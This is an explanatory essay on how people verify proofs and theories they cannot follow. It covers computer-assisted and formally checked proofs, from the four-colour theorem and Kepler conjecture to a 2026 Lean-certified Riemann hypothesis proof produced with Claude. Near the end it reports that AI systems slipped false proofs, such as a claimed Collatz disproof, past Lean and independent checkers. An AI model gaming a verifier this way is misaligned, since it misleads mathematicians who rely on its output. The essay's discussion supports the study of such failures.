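# Can people verify proofs and scientific theories they cannot follow?

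## What it means to check a claim you cannot follow

People often have to decide whether to believe a claim when they cannot read through the case for it. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) settled an old question about whole numbers with a computer-generated proof that fills almost 200 terabytes. A government minister may receive a forecast from a climate model whose builders cannot fully explain its successes. Nobody can go through all the steps in either case, but a mathematician judging the proof and a minister judging the forecast both still need a reason to accept or reject it.

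Philosophers of mathematics took up this problem in the late 1970s, after a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem, and philosophers of science came to it through computer simulation. AI has since made it common. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions. For a substantial number of these, no expert has volunteered to check the argument, and some submitters say they are not qualified to check it themselves.

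### Following, verifying and understanding why

Following a claim means grasping each step of the case for it and how the steps fit together. Verifying a claim means getting good reason to believe it is true, whether or not one can follow it. A person can do either without understanding why the claim is true.

*The Wandering Must Continue* (Park, 2026) uses the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 as an illustration. The example shows the difference between verifying a claim, following its proof and understanding why it is true. A patient person can confirm that the total is 5,050 with ninety-nine additions, and so follow a complete proof without any idea why the total comes out as it does. The reason becomes clear if you write the numbers in a row and again underneath in reverse order. Each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100 and one row makes half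 of that. The pairing also gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to any *n*, which is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, whereas the ninety-nine additions give only one total. Someone who asks a reliable friend with a calculator has also verified the total, but without following any proof.

Philosophers similarly distinguish knowing a theorem from knowing its proof. According to *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2021), a study of very large joint proofs, a person can learn that a theorem is correct from testimony or from a computer. Knowing the proof means understanding its overall structure and key steps, and being able to carry out most of them. This knowledge comes in degrees, so one student can know a proof better than another.

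For most of the history of mathematics, whoever solved a hard problem usually understood the solution and could explain it to others. Tao argues that AI may change this, and that mathematicians may soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understands well enough to explain. How much that matters depends on what a person wants from the proof. An engineer who relies on a formula needs to know that it is true, while a mathematician who hopes to prove the next theorem also needs to understand why a result is true.

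### Surveyable proofs and opaque processes

A surveyable proof is one that a competent person can read through and check in full. The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made this idea central to the debate in 1979, when he responded to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* quotes his view that the mathematician surveys the proof in its entirety "and thereby comes to know the conclusion". Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is surveyable. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by each prime in the list. Its prime factors must therefore be missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

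Ludwig Wittgenstein had earlier used the word "surveyable" more narrowly. According to *A mathematical proof must be surveyable* (2006), he required that people be able to reproduce a proof with certainty, much as they would a picture. A proof with too many symbols fails this test even if every line is elementary, because nobody could be sure that the copy was the same proof.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls the corresponding idea for processes epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the parts that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of creature they are. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque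 to humans because the computations are too many and too fast for any person or group to reproduce.

Climate models are difficult to follow only partly because of sheer quantity. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has observed that the people who build and use these models do not always know which features account for a model's successes and failures, a point Doboszewski and Elder take up in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). Neural networks add a further difficulty, which Humphreys later called representational opacity. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), the term covers both how a network builds its internal model of the data and what that model represents.

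Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that researchers may believe the results of an opaque simulation, without anyone surveying its steps, if the process that produces the results is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism and name four sources of evidence for reliability: testing the program against its specification and against the world, finding that different models agree, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Julian Newman has argued that opacity is mostly a symptom of bad engineering, and that well-designed software is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering often hides detail on purpose, so that programmers need not think about what happens beneath the level they are working on.

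A program's good record is a weaker guide to new cases, because the record comes from questions people could answer by other means, and they most want to use the program on questions they cannot. To address this, Doboszewski and Elder say that astronomers imaging black holes should trust machine learning only where other methods provide an independent check. They are also less comfortable with simulations of the hot plasma around Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They take the opacity of these simulations as a sign that physicists do not yet understand their own models.

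An opaque process can still yield a claim that anyone can check. If a computer produced two factors of a large number by a method nobody could reconstruct, a person could multiply them to check that they give the original number.

### How a claim outruns a person

Some proofs are too long for a person to read. Heule, Kullmann and Marek asked whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither group contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. If such a division existed up to some chosen limit, a list of which number goes in which group would be enough to prove it, and a reader could check the list by looking for forbidden triples. The answer was no, so the proof had to rule out every possible division, and it takes up 200 terabytes. Each step is elementary logic, but at one byte per character, a person reading a thousand characters a minute without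 a break would need about 380,000 years to finish.

A second team later rechecked the result with a program that had itself passed a formal check. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that confirming all one million cases took 2,608 days of processor time. It adds that the result holds provided that the original translation of the problem into logical formulas was correct. A person has to judge that translation, which is short enough to read.

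A long proof that nobody has read yet is different from one that nobody could read. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) predicts that AI systems will soon produce unreadable proofs, because their training rewards proofs that a proof checker accepts and gives no credit for legibility. In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann present a proof that already exists, the triples proof, as an example of proofs "beyond human understanding".

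Other claims span so many specialisms that different people have to read different parts of the case. The philosopher John Hardwig's example was a measurement in particle physics, published by a research team whose members could not each vouch for all of it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that a person can have good reasons for a belief through other people. He thought this left an awkward choice. Either someone can know a thing "vicariously", without possessing the evidence, or the community knows it and no single member does. He found the second option easier to accept. For the person who has to decide, the practical problem is that a specialist who relies on a result from another field may misread it.

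Finally, a claim may rest on concepts the person lacks. Someone who has never studied calculus cannot follow even the opening lines of a paper on fluid flow, however short. People can usually learn the concepts they need, but perhaps not always. In *The Legibility Problem*, the biologist Matthew Carter worries about AI-generated findings expressed in concepts "that do not map onto our own".

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models already use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They argue, in part, that an idealised space of internal states has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, because one can number all the descriptions 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not all the properties. This shows that such distinctions are possible, but Pierucci and colleagues grant that it takes experiments to find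 out whether trained models use any. They also point out that researchers could locate such a distinction inside a model, alter it and measure what changes, and still be unable to say what it distinguishes.

### Cole's factors, and a game of chess

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Cole gave a talk to the American Mathematical Society without speaking. According to the Mathematical Association of America, he calculated 2 to the 67th power minus 1 on the blackboard, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. Both calculations gave 147,573,952,589,676,412,927. Cole told E. T. Bell in 1911 that it had taken him "three years of Sundays" to find the factors.

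Cole had shown that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, meaning it is a product of two smaller whole numbers. Anyone in the audience could check this with school arithmetic. The long multiplication takes 108 products of single digits and some careful addition, perhaps an hour's work including a recheck. Finding the factors takes far more work. Any prime factor of this number must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 134, but even with that shortcut, a person trying candidates in order would reach the factor 193,707,721 only on the 1,445,580th try.

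The two factors are a certificate, which is extra information that makes a claim easy to check. It replaces an argument that people cannot follow with one that they can. The checker needs to know what "composite" means and to see why the multiplication proves that the number is composite. She does not need to know how Cole searched, or whether he was honest, because the product would be the same if he had guessed. But she does not learn why the number has these factors.

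Édouard Lucas had already shown in 1876 that the number is composite, without finding any factors, as ThatsMaths' *Lecture sans paroles* (2016) notes. Until Cole's talk in 1903, a doubter had to either follow Lucas's reasoning and repeat his calculation or take his word. After the talk, far more people could verify the same claim.

Many strong players believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Chess is a finite game in which both players see everything, so the claim is either true or false. A proof would have to show that each side can always avoid losing, whatever the other does. For Black alone, this means having a good reply to every move White could make at every turn. If White has thirty moves to choose from each time, there are about 590 trillion lines of play after ten White moves. Many lines lead to the same position, which reduces the work, but not nearly enough,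 and nobody knows a short certificate for the draw.

People rely instead on the strength of chess programs. Carter describes players trusting engines whose moves make no sense to them, because the engines are plainly better than they are. An engine's strength is a fair reason to believe that a move it recommends is good, but a much weaker reason to believe that chess is a draw, since a program that has never lost could still lose to a line nobody has tried. Cole's case was lucky in that checking the answer was easier than finding it, and whether this is generally true is an open question.

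### Proofs and theories

A proof can settle a mathematical claim because, if the axioms hold and each step is valid, the conclusion holds everywhere and permanently. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* calls proof an "inquiry stopper" because nobody can make a proved theorem more proved, although a second proof can raise confidence that the first contained no slip. Examples alone are not enough. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, for every even number up to more than a billion billion, but it remains unproved.

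An empirical theory needs accurate predictions as well as valid steps. Physicists may derive a prediction without error and then observe something different. Even when the prediction is correct, they have tested the theory against a limited number of observations, made in the conditions they could reach. The next observation may contradict the theory, so no number of successful tests can conclusively confirm it.

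Proofs and scientific theories also differ in how much people can learn from a failure. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has proposed that a good proof should be "convertible", meaning that if someone found a counterexample to the theorem, a reader could use it to find the wrong step in the argument. Scientists often have more trouble locating the fault behind a failed prediction, because it may lie in the theory, the instrument or an assumption connecting the two.

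An outsider can, though, check some of a theory's predictions without understanding the theory. A person who knows no astronomy can go outside at the predicted time and see whether an eclipse happens. Similarly, Carter notes that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some seventy years, though researchers still do not fully understand its mechanism. Doctors prescribe it based on human experience, including clinical trials, which they can weigh without a complete theory of the drug. This evidence supports the claim that metformin helps patients like those in the trials. It gives much less support to any particular account of how the drug works, and even less to predictions about kinds of patients nobody has studied.

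### Ways of checking

People who cannot follow a claim can check it in several ways. They can write the proof as computer code and have a program check every step, but they must still judge whether the program is sound and whether the code states the theorem they meant. They can divide the case for the claim among many people, each of whom follows one part. They can question two advocates, human or AI, who argue for opposite answers, in the hope that a false answer is harder to defend. They can trust experts, but must then decide which ones to trust when experts disagree. If the claim is about the world, they can ask for predictions from people who don't yet know the answers, and count how many come true. Or they can learn the material until they can follow the claim, though this may take years and would fail for any theory that is beyond human minds in principle.

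## The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture: proofs checked by computer

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, a former mathematics student in London, was colouring a map of the English counties and noticed that he needed only four colours to give neighbouring counties different colours. He asked whether four colours are enough for every map. Two regions count as neighbours only if they share a stretch of border. If a single shared point were enough, a cake cut into five slices would need five colours, because all the slices meet at the centre. The question stayed open until 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough, using more than a thousand hours of computing (Wilson, 2016, *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*).

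### How Appel and Haken proved it

Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries. Mathematicians already knew that they need only consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each meeting point. Appel and Haken looked for a list of small groups of countries, called configurations, with two properties:

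- The list is *unavoidable*, meaning that every such map contains at least one configuration on it.
- Each configuration is *reducible*, meaning that any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to the configuration, perhaps after some recolouring.

If any map needed five colours, the smallest such map could not contain a reducible configuration, because four colours would be enough for the rest of the map and therefore for the whole. But it would have to contain at least one configuration from any unavoidable list. So if every configuration in an unavoidable list is reducible, no map needs five colours.

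Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, tried a very short list in 1879. Euler's formula (countries plus meeting points equals borders plus 2) implies that every map of this kind has a country with at most five sides, so countries with two, three, four and five sides form an unavoidable list. A three-sided country is reducible because its neighbours use at most three colours. The four neighbours of a four-sided country might be red, blue, green and yellow, in that order. Kempe swapped red and green throughout the connected patch of red and green countries containing the red neighbour. If the patch does not reach the green neighbour, red becomes free for the country in the middle. If it does, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, and a similar swap of blue and yellow frees blue. For five-sided countries Kempe made two swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that one swap can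 spoil the other.

Later mathematicians replaced the pentagon with larger configurations. The German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented a method called discharging to prove that a list of configurations is unavoidable. Each country with *k* sides gets a "charge" of 6 − *k*, so a pentagon has 1, a hexagon 0 and a heptagon −1. Euler's formula implies that the charges on the whole map add up to 12. The prover then moves charge between neighbours by fixed rules that keep the total at 12. If every country on a map with nothing on the list would end with zero or less, the total could not be 12, so no such map exists.

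Wilson illustrates the method with a list that Paul Wernicke found in 1904: countries with two, three or four sides, two adjacent pentagons, and a pentagon next to a hexagon. In a map with none of these, all of a pentagon's neighbours have at least seven sides. If each pentagon gives a fifth of a unit to each neighbour, it is left with zero. A heptagon starts at −1 and would need at least six neighbouring pentagons to end above zero, but then two of the pentagons would touch. Larger countries are even further from ending above zero.

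Checking reducibility takes more computing. In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff proved that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. Six countries surround it, and there are 31 essentially different ways to colour them. Sixteen of these extend to the diamond directly, and the rest do after colour swaps. For a ring of fourteen countries, the number of colourings rises to 199,291.

Appel and Haken worked out their discharging procedure by hand. It had 487 rules and required them to examine about 10,000 cases. With the graduate student John Koch, they used about 1,200 hours of computer time to test some 2,000 configurations, and their published list has 1,482. They estimated that a person working 40 hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations.

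### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that if mathematicians accepted this proof, they had changed what they meant by "proof". On the traditional view, knowledge gained by surveying a proof is a priori, meaning that it does not rest on observation. But no mathematician has surveyed the reducibility calculations, so belief in the theorem rests partly on evidence from experience that the computer and the program worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem only a posteriori, much as they know a result in physics. The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote his claim that the use of computers "introduces empirical experiments into mathematics". He also imagined a computer reporting an inconsistency in mathematics itself, with a proof too long for anyone to understand, which raises the question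 of whether the machine's record would be enough to make mathematicians accept it.

Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how people find out whether they have one, not part of what makes it a proof. Whether a proof can be surveyed also depends on the reader. Mathematicians do not reject a proof because students find it hard, so they need not reject one because professionals do. This is a good defence of the concept of proof, but it does little to help someone decide whether to believe the theorem. A student can study until she can follow the argument, whereas nobody can spend five years on each of hundreds of configurations. Appel and Haken had a proof if the calculations contain no mistake, but a doubter still wants to know how anyone can tell whether they do.

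Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that the proof depends on experience but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a long calculation must believe that the person or machine that did it made no mistakes. The history of the four-colour theorem supports them, because most of the known mistakes were in the part done by hand. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of it in the summer of 1976 and found about 800 mistakes, most of them misprints. When Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to check the proof in the 1990s, the discharging done by hand worried them more than the computing. They gave up after a week and spent a year on their own proof, which used 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. A computer checked both parts.

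Two people who repeat a sum by hand will probably not make the same slip, but a faulty program makes the same mistake every time. Gonthier notes in *Formal Proof* that running code repeatedly on the same input is weak evidence because it cannot reveal a programmer's error.

Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that knowledge gained from a computer can still be a priori. A mathematician working through a long proof relies on memory to keep track of earlier steps, and nobody thinks this makes the proof an experiment. Burge thinks reading a computer's output can play a similar role, because the mathematician learns the result by sight but mathematical reasoning supports it. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, agree that Appel and Haken's proof can provide a priori knowledge, since their program automated forms of reasoning that people already used. But they think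 the opacity of language models makes it harder to gain a priori knowledge directly from them.

Burge may be right about the kind of knowledge involved, but his argument does not show how confident we should be in the proof. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Cognition through Understanding*, he holds that a belief with a priori support can still be wrong and that later evidence can overturn it. Whichever philosopher is right, someone who suspects a bug in the program needs a way to look for it. Swart (1980), who had been working on his own proof of the theorem, also held that all mathematical truths are a priori, but he proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem.

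### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that nobody can pack equal balls more tightly than in the usual pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74 per cent of space. In August 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof. They reduced the problem to one ball and its near neighbours. A computer then listed every pattern of neighbours that a counterexample could have, and further calculations ruled out each pattern.

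The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls that the review went on for years until the referees quit. In 2003 they reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not verify all the computer calculations. An editor told Hales that they would not be able to certify it in future either, because they had run out of energy. The *Annals* published a version in 2005, and *Discrete and Computational Geometry* published the full proof in 2006. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2010) quotes the second journal's editors, who called the reviewing "a particularly enormous and daunting task". Most of the reviewing took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

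The referees had checked many individual claims and found them essentially correct. Their doubts were about the parts they had not checked, and another panel would have faced the same amount of work. In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write the whole proof in a form that a computer could check step by step.

### How a proof assistant works

Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so that a mechanical procedure can check it. A proof assistant is software for writing and checking such proofs. To prove in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user might start with a definition and a statement:

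```
def Even (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add (m n : Nat) : Even m → Even n → Even (m + n)
```

The definition is that a whole number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*. The statement is that if whole numbers *m* and *n* are both even, then *m* + *n* is even.

Next the user needs a proof term, a piece of code that represents the proof. In Lean, a proof that *m* is even is a pair: some number *a*, and a proof that *m* = 2*a*. The proof term for the theorem is a function that takes such a pair for *m* and another for *n*, consisting of a number *b* and a proof that *n* = 2*b*. It returns a pair for *m* + *n*, consisting of the number *a* + *b* and a proof that *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*). To prove this last equation, the function replaces *m* with 2*a* and *n* with 2*b*, then uses the law that 2(*a* + *b*) = 2*a* + 2*b*, which is proved in Lean's library. Users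 rarely write out the whole term. They type short commands called tactics, and the software builds the term from them.

The kernel then checks the term. If one part turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and another part is a proof of A, the kernel accepts the combination as a proof of B. If the user had written *a* + 1 instead of *a* + *b*, the equation would no longer match and the kernel would reject the term. The kernel checked the library's theorems in the same way, so the whole argument rests on definitions, the kernel's rules, and axioms, which are statements the system accepts without proof. HOL Light, the proof assistant Hales chose for most of Flyspeck, has ten basic rules and three axioms. One axiom is that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input.

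A small kernel matters because only the kernel can accept a theorem as proved. A tactic may have a bug, and a person or an AI system may suggest a bad step, but the kernel will reject the resulting proof. HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines of code, according to Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. Specialists can study a program of that length closely, and they have also used formal methods to check the kernel.

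The kernel cannot check whether a definition matches the ordinary meaning of its name. If the user had typed 3 instead of 2 in the definition of "Even", the same proof would work, because the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three, and Lean would report `even_add` as proved. The kernel also accepts any axiom that a user adds, and a false axiom could make every statement provable. So a person still has to read the definitions, the statement and the list of axioms, and judge whether the formal statement is faithful, meaning that it matches the claim in ordinary language.

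### What Gonthier and Hales had to check

Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, started in 2000 by formally proving that part of the program from the 1990s proof of the four-colour theorem met its specification. This didn't show that the specification itself was correct, so he formalised the whole theorem using a proof assistant called Coq, finishing in 2005.

Gonthier's first complete version was about "hypermaps", which describe maps by finite lists of points and links. The theorem was correct, but a sceptic would have had to read about 5,000 lines of definitions to see that it was the four-colour theorem. He therefore proved a further version about regions of the ordinary plane, which rests on about 40 lines of elementary topology and 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers. The definitions still need care. He calls two regions adjacent if their edges share a point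 that is not a corner, where a corner is a point on the edge of at least three regions, so slices of cake that touch only at the centre are not adjacent.

Gonthier proved once that his program for testing configurations gives correct answers. Coq could then run the program and accept the result without writing out every case, so the proof for a configuration with 20 million cases took two lines.

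Hales and his collaborators finished Flyspeck in August 2014, after about twenty years of work in total by teams in Pittsburgh, Munich, Hanoi and elsewhere. The code is about half a million lines long. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but the proof also relies on hundreds of difficult inequalities, and checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud. In October 2014 a second run at Radboud University took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

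Some of the calculations became easier to check than to do. To rule out a pattern of neighbours, the proof shows that a set of simple inequalities has no solution. For example, no *x* and *y* satisfy all three of *x* − 1.42*y* ≤ 3.15, *x* + *y* ≤ 6 and *x* ≥ 5. Multiplying the second by 1.42 and adding it to the first gives 2.42*x* ≤ 11.67, so *x* is less than 4.83, which contradicts the third. The multiplier is a certificate, like Cole's factors, and the proof assistant only has to check the addition. Flyspeck needed 43,078 checks of this kind, which took about 15 hours.

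The project found hundreds of small errors and, in the most difficult part of the original text, one significant error, which Hales and others corrected. It also found a bug in the original program that listed the patterns, which had not affected the 1998 proof but had left two patterns out of an early draft of the revised proof. Although the theorem was true, the twelve referees had been right not to certify the original proof.

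Flyspeck certified the theorem, not the 1998 proof. Hales had rewritten the argument for formalisation, partly around a new way of dividing space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, and Hales and colleagues say they cannot call the original free of errors. The certified statement is that for any packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number *c* such that a sphere of radius *r* (at least 1) contains at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*² of their centres. As the sphere grows, the second term becomes negligible beside the first, which corresponds to filling 74 per cent of the space. Someone who knows a little school geometry can check that this is Kepler's claim.

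"A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture" says where a mistake is most likely to remain. One part of the proof is in a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and its main statement was translated into HOL Light by hand. An auditor should compare the two versions, check that nobody has added axioms, and assume that the proof assistants' users might have cheated.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Hales turned to a computer because his referees had given up, whereas Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist at the University of Bonn, did so because he doubted his own proof. He and Dustin Clausen had proved a theorem about "liquid vector spaces" as part of their attempt to rebuild areas of analysis on algebraic foundations. Scholze suspected that nobody else had looked closely at the details. On 5 December 2020, in *Liquid tensor experiment*, he challenged others to formalise the proof.

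Johan Commelin and other Lean users took up the challenge. The theorem's statement is short, but it uses many concepts that Lean's library lacked, so they had to define these first. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought it very unlikely that a computer could check such a proof. He suspected a clever plot to make people work through the details, and later wrote in *Various Math Items* that he seemed to have been wrong. On 28 May 2021 the team finished the technical core, the part Scholze had worried about. The Lean community's *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (2022) dates the end of the project to 14 July 2022.

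Scholze learned that the theorem was correct and why his proof worked. In June 2021 he wrote that he had not understood why the argument had to move from the real numbers to a more complicated system built from whole numbers. The formalisation needed some facts about convex shapes, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. Working on these made him see that the argument turns a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the whole numbers. Commelin also found a simpler substitute for one of the heaviest tools in the original proof. These insights came from people working through the steps and asking Scholze about them, and the kernel's check alone would not have produced them.

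## The Riemann hypothesis, 2026: a certified proof that nobody has read

When Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check his theorem, he could answer questions about the proof, which he had written with a colleague. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he could only partly explain. He had produced the proof, about 17 million lines long, with Claude, the company's AI model. The Lean community certified it the next day, so mathematicians had strong reason to believe the hypothesis before anyone had read the proof.

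### What the hypothesis claims

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. They make up 25 per cent of the whole numbers up to 100, but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. In 1896 mathematicians proved the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below any given number. A standard version of the estimate gives about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. The theorem guarantees that the error becomes a negligible share of the total as the numbers grow, but the error itself could still become very large.

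In 1859 Bernhard Riemann had linked the size of this error to the zeta function. For any number *s* greater than 1, the function is the sum 1 + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* + 1/4*ˢ* and so on, which comes to about 1.645 when *s* is 2. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have two parts and correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a first coordinate, called the real part, of exactly ½, so they lie on one vertical line.

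A zero's position matters because each zero adds a ripple to the count of primes. Apart from slowly changing factors, the ripple's height near a number *x* is *x* raised to the power of the zero's real part. At a million, a real part of 0.5 gives 1,000, whereas 0.9 would give about 250,000. If the hypothesis is true, the count therefore stays as close to the estimate as possible. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the line, which still left infinitely many unchecked.

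### What Alpöge released

On 20 November, Alpöge published a four-page note on his website with links to the code, but no conventional paper. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a summary of a Japanese report, the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take 201 days. Work had begun in earnest on 6 October, and the decisive combination of methods came on 15 November. By the next day, Alpöge and Claude had extended the proof to the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

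Alpöge wrote that he had steered the project towards a promising approach but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, 2026). Some of the methods come from outside his field. Several outlets repeated his remark that the work filled 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke.

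Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in the same week, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mint adds that Alpöge messaged the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce the result so close to the stock market debut. The company stood to gain from a major success, which is a good reason to give its own word little weight. This matters less for the proof, because anyone with a large enough computer could download the files and check them.

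### How others checked it

In a joint statement on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, they had checked that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that its final theorem is the expected one, and that the proof is valid.

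Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that formalised the theory behind it. In essence, the statement is:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires one everywhere, so Mathlib supplies a placeholder value. People wrote this statement before Alpöge's project began, so nobody could have shaped it to suit his proof.

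A sceptic also needs to know that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function, but can check this without reading its technical definition. Mathlib contains proofs that the function equals the sum given above wherever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is smooth, in the sense used in complex analysis, everywhere except at 1. Only the zeta function has both properties. Loeffler and Stoll's project also used its definitions to prove Dirichlet's classical theorem about primes, which would have been hard if those definitions were wrong.

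Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, kept a public log of his own checks. He compiled all 175,187 files and ran the proof through checkers written independently of Lean's official kernel. One of them, nanoda, accepted it after about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, after a little over three minutes. A third, lean4lean, reached a limit on computing steps in five files and accepted them after he raised the limit. He confirmed that the code proves five target statements, including Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and used the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to it.

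Reports differ on when the checking was complete. Lean's official kernel checks each proof as its file compiles. Verifiers can then "replay" the finished proofs, giving them to the kernel again in case something interfered the first time. Mint's account of the joint statement lists the official kernel among the programs that had examined the proof by 21 November. According to ixbt.com's *Гипотеза Римана*, the official kernel's replay of the complete proof and an end-to-end check were still running when Sutherland updated his log on 22 November at 16:10 UTC. On the same day, unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that every file had passed compilation and kernel replay.

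Both reports could be right, since a checker can replay the files one at a time or the whole proof at once. Later coverage does not give an end date for the longer run. The gap matters little, because by 22 November the official kernel had checked every file at least once, and nanoda and con-leche had accepted the whole proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo later repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026).

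### What a believer still has to trust

Even if the checking programs worked correctly, they could have certified a statement that differs from the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* omits this and several other possibilities when it claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof on the day of its release. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he added that one has to be careful that Lean is proving "the thing that you want it to be proving". Comparing the formal statement with Mathlib's largely met this concern.

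Sutherland also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these allow one to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and to treat objects as equal if they are equivalent in some chosen respect. Most mathematicians already reason this way, and none of the three axioms is a hidden form of the Riemann hypothesis.

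A Lean file can run its own programs while it compiles, and a hostile author could use this to tamper with the check. The verifiers therefore also worked from an export, a plain list of definitions and proof steps with nothing in it to run. If the exporting program garbled a step, the checkers would probably reject the proof. It would be worse if the export proved a different theorem, because the checkers could accept it, so the verifiers had to compare the theorem statements in the export as well.

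Using several checkers guards against bugs in any one of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Suppose that a proof contains a fatal error, and that each of three checkers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing it because of a bug. If the bugs are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a billion. But suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three share a fault that hides the error, perhaps because their programmers misread the same rule. The chance that all three miss the error is then just over 1 in 10,000, and adding a fourth checker with the same fault would barely reduce it.

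Checkers have shared faults. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, describe a "summer of Lean soundness bugs", a phrase they take from Terence Tao. AI systems found ways to get false proofs past Lean, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1.) DeMillo and Lipton report that independent checkers also missed the errors, including nanoda, which Sutherland later ran on Alpöge's proof.

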